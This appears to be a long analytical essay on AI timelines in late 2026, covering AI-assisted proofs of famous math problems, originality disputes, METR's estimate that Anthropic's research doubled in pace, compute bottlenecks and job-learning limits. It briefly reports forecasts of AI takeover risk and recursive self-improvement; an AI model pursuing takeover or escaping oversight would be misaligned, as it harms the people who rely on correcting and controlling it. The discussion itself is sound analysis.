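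Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis together. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge as saying he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is therefore little evidence on whether AI can have the decisive idea by itself.

Navier–Stokes is harder to judge, because Alpöge had been working on related problems with Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. According to Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, they had spent almost a year on this work, using Claude and Codex, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. They then learned that an OpenAI team was taking a similar approach to a related problem, and that the team had started only after news of their work reached the company. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI's model had trained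 on their Codex sessions, which contained all their drafts. OpenAI told him that the model didn't look up user data, but he says he got no answer about training.

OpenAI has denied all the allegations about the proof's origins, as Howlett (2026) reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. OpenAI says that neither its staff nor its agents saw Alpöge and Buckmaster's work before the pair published it, and that the proofs differ significantly. Alpöge and Buckmaster had solved a version of the Euler problem that includes an outside force, whereas OpenAI's agents solved it without one. But the company can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, though it thinks this unlikely.

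Even if nothing leaked, the rumour helped. Mathematicians who hear that somebody has solved a problem know that it can be solved now, which is a good reason to devote a lot of resources to it. The agents had this help and earlier mathematicians did not, so the Navier–Stokes result is weaker evidence of an originary idea than the spanning tree algorithm.

It is hard to deny, though, that some of AI's ideas now satisfy Benson-Tilsen's own rule that a new idea must be originary. The 2026 results also break his limit of two out of three. The algorithm is new and useful, and no person had managed to find it. It came from the same general-purpose model that plays unfamiliar games perfectly when it has enough memory. To defend the rule, he would have to argue that such a model still doesn't really understand across fields, and it is no longer clear what evidence would show that it did.

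### Do the proofs contain new concepts?

A proof can contain a new idea, such as an unexpected place to start, without containing a new concept that other people can use elsewhere. Évariste Galois formed such a concept around 1830, while working on the old question of which equations have solutions that can be written as a formula. He looked at the ways of swapping an equation's solutions around and treated all those swaps together as a single object, now called a group. Few people today are interested in the answer itself, but groups turned up throughout mathematics and physics, and the study of them became a field.

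In principle, anybody could have defined a group using existing concepts. But one could define endless other things that way, nearly all of them useless, and Galois's achievement was to see that this one was worth having. Benson-Tilsen's first prediction is about this ability to recognize which concepts are worth having.

So far, the AI proofs seem to have provided answers rather than new concepts like groups. Brumfiel (2026), in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, reported two weeks after the Navier–Stokes announcement that mathematicians were learning little from the solution. One possible explanation is that the agents used only known concepts, and succeeded because they could try far more combinations than people have patience for. Another is that they invented something useful that nobody has yet found in the proof.

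Even if a problem has gone unsolved for 90 years, existing concepts may be enough to solve it. Benson-Tilsen's "missing update" may apply here too, since proving a famous theorem, like holding a fluent conversation, may require less than people supposed. With a known method, 10,000 agents working together can make a lot of progress.

The shortest proofs are harder to explain that way. The invariant subspace paper is only five pages long, and the solution to the 60-year-old Erdős problem took less than one. A short proof may follow thousands of failed attempts, but it shows something simple that every expert missed, and we normally credit a person who finds such a thing with insight. Still, the insight may have been to use a known tool in a new setting. In the invariant subspace case, mathematicians had already constructed operators of the required kind on other infinite-dimensional spaces,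 so they knew it was worth looking for one here.

The Riemann proof is two weeks old and 17 million lines long, which is too long for anyone to read. The 76,000-line version, which appeared within five days, is more than 200 times shorter, so the argument didn't need most of that length. If the proof contains an important concept, mathematicians have a much better chance of finding it in the short version. They may still take a while. Galois's main paper, for example, wasn't published until 1846, fourteen years after his death.

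### Where AI has relied on old ideas

Some of AI's other mathematical successes fit Benson-Tilsen's account much better. An elliptic curve is a kind of equation, such as y² = x³ − 2, and its rank measures how plentiful its solutions in whole numbers and fractions are. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32. But according to Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (November 2026), the searches used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit, and finding record curves one by one can't settle that.

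Outside mathematics, the best-known candidate for an AI discovery is a system of enzymes that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted to edit genes. Anthropic announced in September that about 950 Claude agents had found it in 21 hours by searching DNA databases. Together, the agents searched for about 20,000 hours, equivalent to ten years of full-time work for one person.

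CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He didn't allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic says that it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't see them.

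As in the Navier–Stokes dispute, scientists had typed their unpublished work into the company's own product. As more researchers work this way, it will become harder to show that a model's idea is original, even when it is. The result here is also small, even if Claude deserves all the credit. As of early October, nobody knew what the enzymes do. Finding them took a very thorough search, and any insight will come from explaining them.

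So Benson-Tilsen's second prediction, about insightful science, is holding up well outside mathematics and theoretical computer science. One reason may be that a computer can check a proof in hours, whereas biologists have to grow cells and wait. If so, experimental science would be slower for AI but not fundamentally different.

### What is left of the claim

People call four different things creative: solving a problem somebody has posed, inventing a concept, choosing a question and founding a field.

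AI can now solve mathematical problems that nobody else could, so models can do more than repeat textbook arguments. Demski had guessed that Benson-Tilsen would expect the models of 2027 to have memorised every research paper and still be unable to write a new one. If Benson-Tilsen did expect that, he was proved wrong a year before 2027.

His prediction about concepts still stands, since there is no sign yet that mathematicians have widely adopted even one concept from an AI, let alone many. But we would probably see no sign yet even if AI had invented several this autumn, because mathematicians take years to find out which concepts are useful.

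There is much less evidence that AI can choose good questions. People picked the targets in all five cases, and at OpenAI they also decided when to drop the other problems. In September, the mathematician Terence Tao called the Millennium problems "lighthouses" that attract human effort, as quoted in Smithsonian Magazine. Choosing such problems requires judging which directions are worth pursuing. Mathematicians chose these partly because they expected people to learn a lot by working on them, and an answer that arrives in 88 hours can leave out most of that learning. Choosing questions and making sense of the answers are still largely human work, though nobody has tried nearly as hard to train AI for either as for proving theorems.

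No AI has founded a field. Hardly any people have either, and it usually takes decades to be sure that somebody has.

Cole Wyeth, who argued against confident short timelines in the comments on the 2025 exchange, still thought late that year that language models had produced no very convincing original insights. But he said this would be hard to judge from outside until they started solving seriously hard problems at the first attempt. Early in 2026, before the big proofs, he lost a bet with Daniel Kokotajlo because of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon, and said he now believed that very short timelines were more likely than not. He added that this measurement was not his main reason for changing his mind.

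Benson-Tilsen's claim could become untestable if its defenders answer every new proof by saying that the necessary concepts must have been somewhere in the data. His actual predictions avoid this, because people can watch for the things he said wouldn't happen. It would count heavily against his claim if mathematicians began using a definition from an AI's paper in their work on other problems, or took up a question that an AI had thought of. Researchers could also train a model only on text written before some concept existed, and see whether it comes up with the concept. A model trained on nothing later than 1820 might invent the mathematical concept of a group, though there may not be enough text from before then to make a capable model.

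His remaining claim is narrower than the one he made in 2025, and it matters less for most definitions of AGI. He says that most people never have an idea of the kind he thinks AGI still needs. A machine that never had one could still do most professional work. His better argument is about the child and the chair. Ordinary people form small concepts of their own all the time, whenever they get to know a new job or a new acquaintance, and nobody gives them a problem statement or checks the result. The 2026 proofs provide little evidence about whether AI can do that, because in every one of them the agents had an exact statement to prove.

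## Can AI speed up its own research enough to supply what is missing?

Even if AI can't form everyday concepts the way people do and needs far too much data to learn most jobs, it could still bring AGI soon by speeding up the research that will fix those weaknesses. This is the strongest reply to arguments about missing abilities because it works whichever ability is missing. AI only has to be good at enough of AI research, and AI companies are training it to do that.

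Tsvi Benson-Tilsen accepted in 2025 that AI could speed up research towards AGI, but thought it unlikely to make that research much more than twice as fast. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was already improving its models at about twice its old pace. This estimate makes Demski's reply much harder to dismiss, but it doesn't refute Benson-Tilsen, because he was talking about the search for missing ideas and METR measured how fast models improve on tests.

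### Taking the mallet

Abram Demski compares supplying AI's missing abilities to a game of whack-a-mole, in which AI may become good enough at research to "take the mallet" before people have hit every mole themselves. AI companies concentrate on programming and on agents that work by themselves, partly because those abilities automate more of the companies' own research. Demski expects that as AI takes over the laborious parts of research, the companies will find out sooner which abilities they still need, and their researchers will have more time to think creatively. He therefore expects changes as big as training on human ratings or reinforcement learning on checkable tasks to arrive more and more often.

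Demski took part of this from *AI 2027*, which convinced him that AI doesn't have to improve steadily at everything. If it keeps getting better at the skills that research needs, its other abilities can catch up later. People can keep supplying the creative ideas in the meantime, so Benson-Tilsen's date could be wrong even if he is right about originary learning.

Benson-Tilsen doubts that AI would speed up research towards AGI by much, because the rare ideas he thinks are missing take a long struggle, not just spare time. He also sees little use in making AI companies faster ("If you work on not-the-thing 3x faster, so what?"), because he thinks they aren't working on those ideas.

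Even the modest speed-up he allows could shorten a timeline a lot if it applied to the ideas themselves. In the Erlang example, doubling the rate at which ideas arrive raised the chance of AGI within fifteen years from 33% to 57%. AI also does more than chores now, since a model supplied the main ideas for the new spanning tree algorithm. But computer scientists could tell that model exactly what they wanted, whereas nobody can yet write down what a missing idea about intelligence has to achieve. And if each idea depends on the one before, thousands of AI systems can't look for all of them at once.

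Faster research is a weaker answer to the objection that companies are working on the wrong thing. If scaling up present methods never leads to AGI, a company that does it ten times as fast reaches the limit of those methods sooner. That might be useful, because researchers tend to look for alternatives once a method stops producing gains, and cheap AI labour would let them try ideas that nobody would fund today. But competition gives companies a strong reason to use that labour on whatever improves the next model.

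### What METR found at Anthropic

METR published its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November 2026. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks on it (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the team didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

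METR's main public measure is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

The result depends considerably on the analysis. Other analytical choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offers two possible reasons for that lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, which would make recent growth look faster than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to tests less than its competitors do. METR settled on about 2 for well-specified tasks, and said that 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it.

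METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but thinks that things besides AI probably contributed in late 2025. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. METR says Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR also says that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure about it too.

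The public has a chart that supports a wide range of answers, and METR's statement that the hidden evidence points to a factor of about 2. There is some reason to believe METR. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR told the public that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. The risk report said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the private version had a central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it also told METR that a true figure above 2 seemed plausible.

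Faster progress doesn't by itself prove that AI caused the speedup. When Epoch AI found an acceleration in April 2026, it credited reasoning models, which people invented. METR's baseline also begins six months before OpenAI released the first reasoning model, so the old pace may be unusually slow, and METR lists this among the ways it could be wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone are also consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and the same pace before and after it. He thinks Anthropic's scores for unreleased models rule this out. Adding the newest of those models raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9.

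The tests are also limited because they consist of well-specified tasks, and the best models now get nearly everything right on many of them. METR says that AI can't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's researchers described signs that it might soon.

### How forecasters responded

Few people had expected the pace to double so soon. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted that AI would speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the AI Futures Project, had given a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. After METR's report, he, Lifland and colleagues all moved that milestone to 2027.

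Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI and recently joined its board, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He put the risk of AI taking over within that year closer to 10% than to 1%. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, wrote that enormous changes might come within months rather than years.

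Patel's change of mind is the most relevant to Demski's argument. For a year and a half, he had been telling people that models were held back by their poor ability to learn on the job. He still thinks so, but in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says he expects superintelligence by 2030, because AI that is good only at AI research could produce the broader abilities it lacks. He points out that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but still can't do his video editor's job.

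These forecasts aren't independent, since a single report about one company moved many of them. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) gives a Superhuman AI Researcher somewhat less than a 50% chance of arriving in 2027. He worries that some people are overreacting, and thinks they should have shortened their timelines months earlier. Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 when it released Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR's report.

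### How much can the slow parts hold back the rest?

Sceptics often argue that research consists of many kinds of work and that the slowest will set the pace. Imagine a project that takes 100 days. AI helps with a share *p* of the work and makes that share *s* times as fast. The rest still takes 100 × (1 − *p*) days, and the part that AI helps with now takes 100 × *p* ÷ *s* days. Dividing the old total by the new one gives:

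speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*)

Engineers know this as Amdahl's law, and use it to work out how much a program gains from extra processors.

| How much faster AI makes the work it helps with | Speed-up if AI helps with half the work | If it helps with 80% | If it helps with 90% | Share AI must help with for a speed-up of 1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 82% |
| 3 times | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 62% |
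| 10 times | 1.8 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 46% |
| without limit | 2 | 5 | 10 | 41% |

Lifland and colleagues get the figure of 1.7 from METR's two estimates, that Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled and that AI caused 80% of the increase. Without AI, Anthropic would then be progressing at 1.2 times its old rate, and 2 ÷ 1.2 is about 1.7. To speed up progress that much, AI would have to do at least 41% of the work, even if it did its share instantly. With the same 80% contribution, the minimum would be 18% if the pace were only 1.3 times the old rate and 53% if it had tripled.

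The minimum share of research that AI must be helping with is probably higher than 41%, because some of Anthropic's progress comes from having more chips, and AI's help with research doesn't make chips arrive sooner. If chips account for half of normal progress, research has to run 2.4 times as fast for total progress to run 1.7 times as fast. AI must then be helping with at least 58% of the research.

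The last row of the table also shows how large a bottleneck must be to keep the speed-up small. If AI can never speed up 10% of the work, research can go at most ten times as fast, which would still allow ten years of progress in one. To limit the speed-up to the factor of two that Benson-Tilsen had in mind, half of the work would have to be permanently impossible for AI to speed up. AI may well be unable to speed up any particular task for now, but it is much harder to show that this will always be true of half the work.

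### Erdil's argument about computing power

Ege Erdil argued in 2025 that experiments would slow AI research down, because AI researchers can't find better algorithms just by thinking. They have to train models and see what happens, and that takes scarce computing power. If a company suddenly had a million brilliant AI researchers, they would have to wait for the same chips to test their ideas.

Many very short timelines rely on what forecasters call a software-only singularity, in which AI finds better algorithms, those algorithms make the AI a better researcher, and the loop continues for a long time without more chips. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave this a 10% to 20% chance of happening over the next three years, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, has a median estimate of 2040 for full automation.

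How much AI can speed up its own research depends heavily on experiments, as an invented example shows. Suppose researchers need six months to double their algorithms' efficiency, and each further doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before. After each doubling, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If only the number of researchers matters, the next doubling takes 6 × 1.5 ÷ 2 = 4.5 months, the one after that takes 3.4 months, and progress keeps accelerating.

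Now suppose that experiments matter as much as researchers do and that the number of experiments stays fixed, with everything else the same as before. A common economic model makes output proportional to the square root of each input, so twice as many researchers get only 1.4 times as much done. The next doubling takes 6 × 1.5 ÷ 1.4 = 6.4 months and the one after that takes 6.8, so progress slows down.

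A good reply is that better algorithms also reduce the computing each experiment needs. If a new method trains the same model with half the computing, a company can run twice as many experiments on the chips it already has, which speeds up the research loop again. How far this goes depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Some improvements only show up in very large training runs, and a company still needs enough chips for those runs.

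METR's report gives Erdil's critics some support. The pace at Anthropic roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from rising further over the next year. But training compute is different from the compute a company uses for experiments, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outside readers can't tell how closely METR examined the bottleneck Erdil describes.

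#### What a twelvefold gain in labour would mean

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) looks for a bottleneck in another way, by comparing how much faster researchers work with how much faster research gets done. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

She reasons that if better algorithms caused the doubling in overall progress, they must be improving about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before, because chips aren't improving any faster. She widens this to 2 to 3 times because nobody knows exactly how much is due to AI. If experiments and labour are equally important and there are no extra experiments, researchers' output has to rise by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so her final estimate is about 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their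 own gain at about 12 times.

That is a striking match, but staff estimates are poor evidence. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticized a staff survey for having too few respondents and too coarse a question, and said that people are bad at judging such things. The amount of code provides some firmer evidence. The typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this "almost certainly" overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa (2026), also at METR, applied several economic models to a similar figure, and in all of them coding agents had more than doubled what a researcher gets done, though some of his colleagues disagree.

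A doubling wouldn't be enough to explain the acceleration METR attributes to AI. By Cotra's square-root rule, it would make algorithms improve 1.4 times as fast. If chips supply half of progress, total progress would then be only about 1.2 times as fast. Either researchers are gaining far more than Kwa's minimum, or AI has caused less of the acceleration than METR thinks.

If the staff are right that they work twelve times as fast, Erdil could argue that the bottleneck is already here, because research has become only two or three times as fast. The effect of further gains in labour depends on which formula is closer to the truth. Under Amdahl's law, if a twelvefold gain in labour makes research 2.4 times as fast, another tenfold gain would raise that to only 2.7, because the time spent waiting for experiments doesn't change. Under Cotra's rule, the same tenfold gain would multiply that speed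 by about three.

The formulas differ on whether thinking can replace experiments. Amdahl's law fits a project that needs a fixed number of training runs, however clever the researchers are, while Cotra's rule fits one where more thought always lets them manage with fewer. Real research is somewhere in between, so a researcher who is good at choosing experiments can make up for a lot of missing chips. Present data fit the two formulas about equally well.

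### Can AI tell which research is worth doing?

Researchers call this skill "taste". It covers small decisions, such as which training run to try next, and large ones, such as which problem to spend five years on. The small decisions are much easier to test.

*“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress* (Todd, 2026) describes a benchmark called TastEval that measures the smaller kind of decision directly. The tested model designs experiments to find out, for example, how best to fine-tune another model for a particular task. A model with better taste picks more efficient experiments and reaches the same performance with less computing. Scores began rising faster around the start of 2026, at about the time Anthropic's research sped up. Better taste would ease Erdil's bottleneck, because a company that needs half as many experiments has in effect doubled its supply of chips.

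Developers could train models on many problems like those in TastEval, because an experiment there either saves computing or doesn't. A larger decision, such as which research programme to pursue, may not prove right or wrong for years, and until then expert opinion is the only way to judge it. One bad sign is that METR's staff saw no use for any of the new AI tests that models designed for them.

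TastEval also starts from a goal somebody has already chosen, so good scores on it don't answer Benson-Tilsen's complaint. AI could become very good at working out the best way to carry out a research programme without being able to tell whether the programme will produce anything useful.

Todd thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on work that is hard to check. He cites a benchmark from Redwood Research in which models and experts score more than a thousand arguments about philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. Models have improved steadily for three years, and on the present trend they would match experts in the first half of 2028. He sees similar progress in a second Redwood test, in which models comment on notes about alignment research and people grade the comments. He grants that research taste may be improving more slowly than most abilities. But both tests measure models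 only against human judgement, which a model could learn to imitate without being able to recognise a good idea that all the experts would reject.

Todd also argues that checkability is a matter of degree. The usual training methods still work where feedback is slow, but they take longer, and some skill carries over from tasks that are easy to check. He expects four more years of present trends to produce AI that is superhuman at many hard-to-check tasks. This could happen much sooner if somebody finds a more efficient way for machines to learn. He thinks the search for one is probably checkable too, and could succeed in as little as a year.

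Cindy Wu, one of the people whose objections Patel answers, argues that AI can improve itself only by raising its score on some measure, and that finding a good measure is most of the work. People have to turn a vague notion such as understanding into a measure that a model can't cheat on. If that takes human judgement each time, automating everything else will help less than it seems to.

Patel replies that AI research already has several good measures. One is pretraining loss, and others would be how quickly a system masters a video game it has never seen, or whether a system trained only on text from before 1700 can work out general relativity. A better learning algorithm should improve results on all of them, because it would be useful for everything. The transformer, for example, began as a way to improve machine translation and now underlies language models. He also paid for a study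 of pretraining from 2019 to 2026, which found that better data had contributed more than better network designs. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering text and generating new text, which AI researchers can do without expertise in other fields.

AI agents running thousands of trials would help most with ideas that show results quickly. If a new way of learning from little data beats the old one in the first month, they have a good chance of finding it. But neural networks did worse than other methods on many tasks for decades, and a small number of people kept working on them anyway. An automated search that kept only each month's best-scoring methods would have dropped them in the 1990s.

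## Why has ordinary work changed less than test scores?

AI test scores have risen sharply, but most offices still run much as they did in 2023. People who doubt short timelines argue that if AI were close to doing all intellectual work, employers would already have given it a large share, because it costs much less than a salary. Jobs and output would then have changed a lot. Since they haven't, the doubters conclude that work must require something the tests leave out.

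### The American economy in late 2026

The figures for the United States do look ordinary:

- Unemployment was 4.0% in November, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026), though hiring had stalled.
- Output per hour in the third quarter was 2.1% higher than a year before, the low end of its range over the past two years, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026).
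- A quarter of businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Among computing and publishing firms the share is above 60%.
- The bank Goldman Sachs, in the same article, counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026.

The consulting firm McKinsey also asks companies whether AI has had any effect on their operating profit. In *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37% said yes, and that share had not grown.

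Companies attribute about 5,000 layoffs a month to AI, in a country where employers normally lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people a month. Some companies may blame AI because it sounds better to investors than weak sales. But the count leaves out people whom companies decided not to hire because of AI. Goldman estimates that construction work tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above its trend, so the AI boom may have created more jobs than it has eliminated.

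The output figure is less informative than it looks, because AI could be quite useful to a sixth of the workforce and barely show up in national statistics. Gallup found in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) that 16% of employees use AI at work daily. If AI made each of them 10% more productive, total output would rise by about 1.6%. Spread over three years, that is roughly half a percentage point a year, and hourly output often changes by more than that for other reasons.

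The figures show that AI does not yet do most intellectual work, which nobody disputes. Whether it will do so in 2028 or 2050 depends on what is holding it back.

### Work that is hard to check

One explanation is that AI improves mainly where a computer can grade the answer, because developers can use reinforcement learning there. A computer can't grade most office work, since a memo, for example, can be accurate and still be useless to the person who asked for it.

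Todd replied in December 2026 that people who say this confuse being worse at something with not improving at it. Part of his evidence is LMCA, the Redwood Research test of how well models judge philosophical arguments.

LMCA contains 1,461 arguments against 560 short statements of a position. According to Epoch AI, a model's score is the correlation between its ratings and the experts' average ratings, multiplied by 100. Experts don't agree perfectly, so even an ideal judge would score about 85. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, by Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), combines LMCA with two smaller tests into an index whose ceiling they estimate at about 91. The best model in August, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 on this index. Scores have risen in roughly a straight line since late 2024. LMCA's makers loosely guess that models will start to approach its ceiling around August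 2027, somewhat sooner than Todd expects them to match the experts.

One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated all but 16 of the arguments. Others rated some of them too and mostly agreed with her, so the ratings don't just reflect one person's taste. But the raters all work in the same small field, so matching their ratings doesn't show that a model could judge something outside it, such as a business plan.

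#### Almost right

Todd's other main example comes from the legal AI company Harvey, whose benchmark tests models on realistic legal work. Artificial Analysis runs a version with 120 private tasks in 24 areas of practice, from mergers to bankruptcy. Each task comes with a list of yes-or-no requirements, and a model completes the task only if it meets every one.

Todd reports that GPT-5.4 completed none of the tasks in March 2026 and that GPT-6.2 completed about 16% by November. Other results are broadly similar. On Mercor's *Harvey LAB* leaderboard, GPT-5.4 scored 1.2% and the later Claude Opus 5 scored 17.8%. Vals AI reports 16.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra but 27.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, so the evidence for Todd's case is slightly stronger than his figure suggests.

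GPT-5.4's failure is surprising given that OpenAI reported it matched or beat professionals in 83.0% of comparisons on GDPval, a test of well-specified tasks from 44 occupations. But on GDPval a document only has to be as good as a professional's, which may itself have flaws, whereas a model fails a Harvey task if it misses one requirement.

GPT-6.2 Astra meets 94.6% of Harvey's individual requirements, according to Vals AI. If each task had 33 requirements and failures were independent, it would complete 16% of tasks, which is what it does. Real tasks vary and mistakes tend to come together, but the same assumption gives a rough idea of what further improvement would do:

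| Individual requirements met | Tasks completed, with 33 requirements each |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 94.6% | 16% |
| 96.3% | 29% |
| 98% | 51% |
| 99% | 72% |
| 99.7% | 91% |

Gemini 4 Argon meets 96.3% of requirements, and its actual score of 27.1% is close to the table's 29%.

Many tests give partial credit, which explains a good deal of the gap between test scores and work. A model that gets 95% of a contract right looks nearly perfect on such a test, but a lawyer still has to read the whole contract to find the other 5%. Most of the benefit to the lawyer comes when the last few mistakes disappear. Sceptics can fairly say that those mistakes may be the hardest to eliminate. But if they aren't, models will suddenly become more useful after years in which test scores rose and office work hardly changed.

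Some customers already find AI's work good enough to buy. Todd reports that spending on AI for law roughly tripled in 2026. The hedge fund manager Ken Griffin called AI's output mostly "garbage" in January. Four months later, he said agents were doing in hours or days what people with finance doctorates used to do in weeks or months.

#### A test that doesn't fit

People still do far better than AI on Humanity's Sixth Sense, a test from the companies Elorian and Scale AI. It has 522 questions about what a picture or short video implies but doesn't show, such as whether a bookcase has room for more books. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 476* that people answer 93.1% correctly and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, answers 53.6% correctly.

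That is a large gap in something people do all day without noticing. But the questions have definite answers that a computer can grade, so the difficulty of checking can't explain why models do badly. In 41% of failures, the model had either missed the detail that decided the answer or mistaken one object, person or role for another, which suggests that much of the trouble is visual. The test is also too new to show a trend. AI scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.26% to nearly perfect within six months, so a low first score is weak evidence of how long a gap will last.

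Developers have also begun to use reinforcement learning on work that is hard to check. Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026) describes training an open Chinese model on tasks in finance, law, consulting and operations, such as writing a memo or a chronology for a lawsuit. The model improved on all six benchmarks the company tried, by a modest 4.1 points on average. The company had to design a suitable reward for each task, which is practical for memos, since every firm writes them, but much less so for the many small tasks that exist in only one office.

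### Learning on the job

Those small tasks are central to the second explanation, which Dwarkesh Patel set out in a 2025 essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast website. He had spent, he guessed, over a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce his show. He wanted them to tidy transcripts and pick out clips, which are short tasks involving only language. He rated their work five out of ten, but was more bothered that it would be no better in six months, whereas his human editors had become extremely good by noticing what he and his audience liked.

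Patel compares using a model to this way of teaching the saxophone. A student tries once and makes a mistake. The teacher sends the student away and gives notes on what went wrong to a new student, who has never touched a saxophone either. However often the teacher revises the notes, they will never be enough to teach someone to play. Patel says models do improve during a session, but a written summary carries only part of that improvement into the next one.

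He thought that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar jobs would ever have disappeared. He gave a 50% chance that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does.

*Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* also notes that AI companies were paying for training environments that taught models to use web browsers and build financial models in Excel. Patel argued that this spending would be pointless if models were about to learn such skills by themselves, and that if they weren't, AGI wasn't near.

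The inference is hasty, because a company might want the revenue now, or might find it cheaper to teach a common skill once than to have every copy learn it. Patel accepts the second point for browser use, but not for most of what a job requires. He gives the example of a biologist who must decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that it would be easy to train a model to do this. Patel replies that her laboratory prepares slides in its own way, and that next week she will have some other small task.

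A person can learn such a task in an afternoon. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the task takes somebody 20 hours a year at $60 an hour, and that a training pipeline for it costs $50,000. The pipeline would take more than 40 years to pay for itself.

#### Is it a missing idea or a matter of degree?

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research replied that human learning on the job probably works much like reinforcement learning. People notice that something went well or badly, then adjust. Current AI is worse at judging its own work and learns less from each experience, but Greenblatt considers both to be differences of degree that are shrinking. He also thought simple fine-tuning would solve Patel's podcasting problems, but that nobody had yet made it into an easy product.

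Greenblatt expects AI to automate AI research before it matches the best people at learning from little experience. He estimates that a human brain performs about 3 × 10^23 operations in a lifetime. A training run of 10^26 operations is more than 300 times that. A machine that learned as much as a person does from the same amount of computation could therefore gain hundreds of lifetimes of experience almost at once, which would put it far beyond any human. So human-level learning would probably be among the last abilities AI gains before superintelligence.

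Much of the visible progress since then has been in memory rather than in lasting learning. For example, the software that raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 helps a model remember what happened earlier in a task, but the model is still relying on notes, like the next saxophone student in Patel's comparison. Models are now much better at using such notes, however, which the comparison leaves out.

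Rich Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, wants to change the network itself. *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview on the website of the investment firm Sequoia Capital, introduces Oak Lab, which the two men founded to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. The main difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that trains on something new loses what it knew. Sutton calls this "totally curable". He also says that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. If he is right, a large part of intelligence is still missing, but he and Javed think they already know how to start on it.

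#### Why Patel changed his mind

In December 2025, Patel thought human-level continual learning could take another five to ten years. He rejected the argument that a million automated researchers would solve the problem sooner, calling it "super implausible" because those researchers would themselves lack a child's ability to learn.

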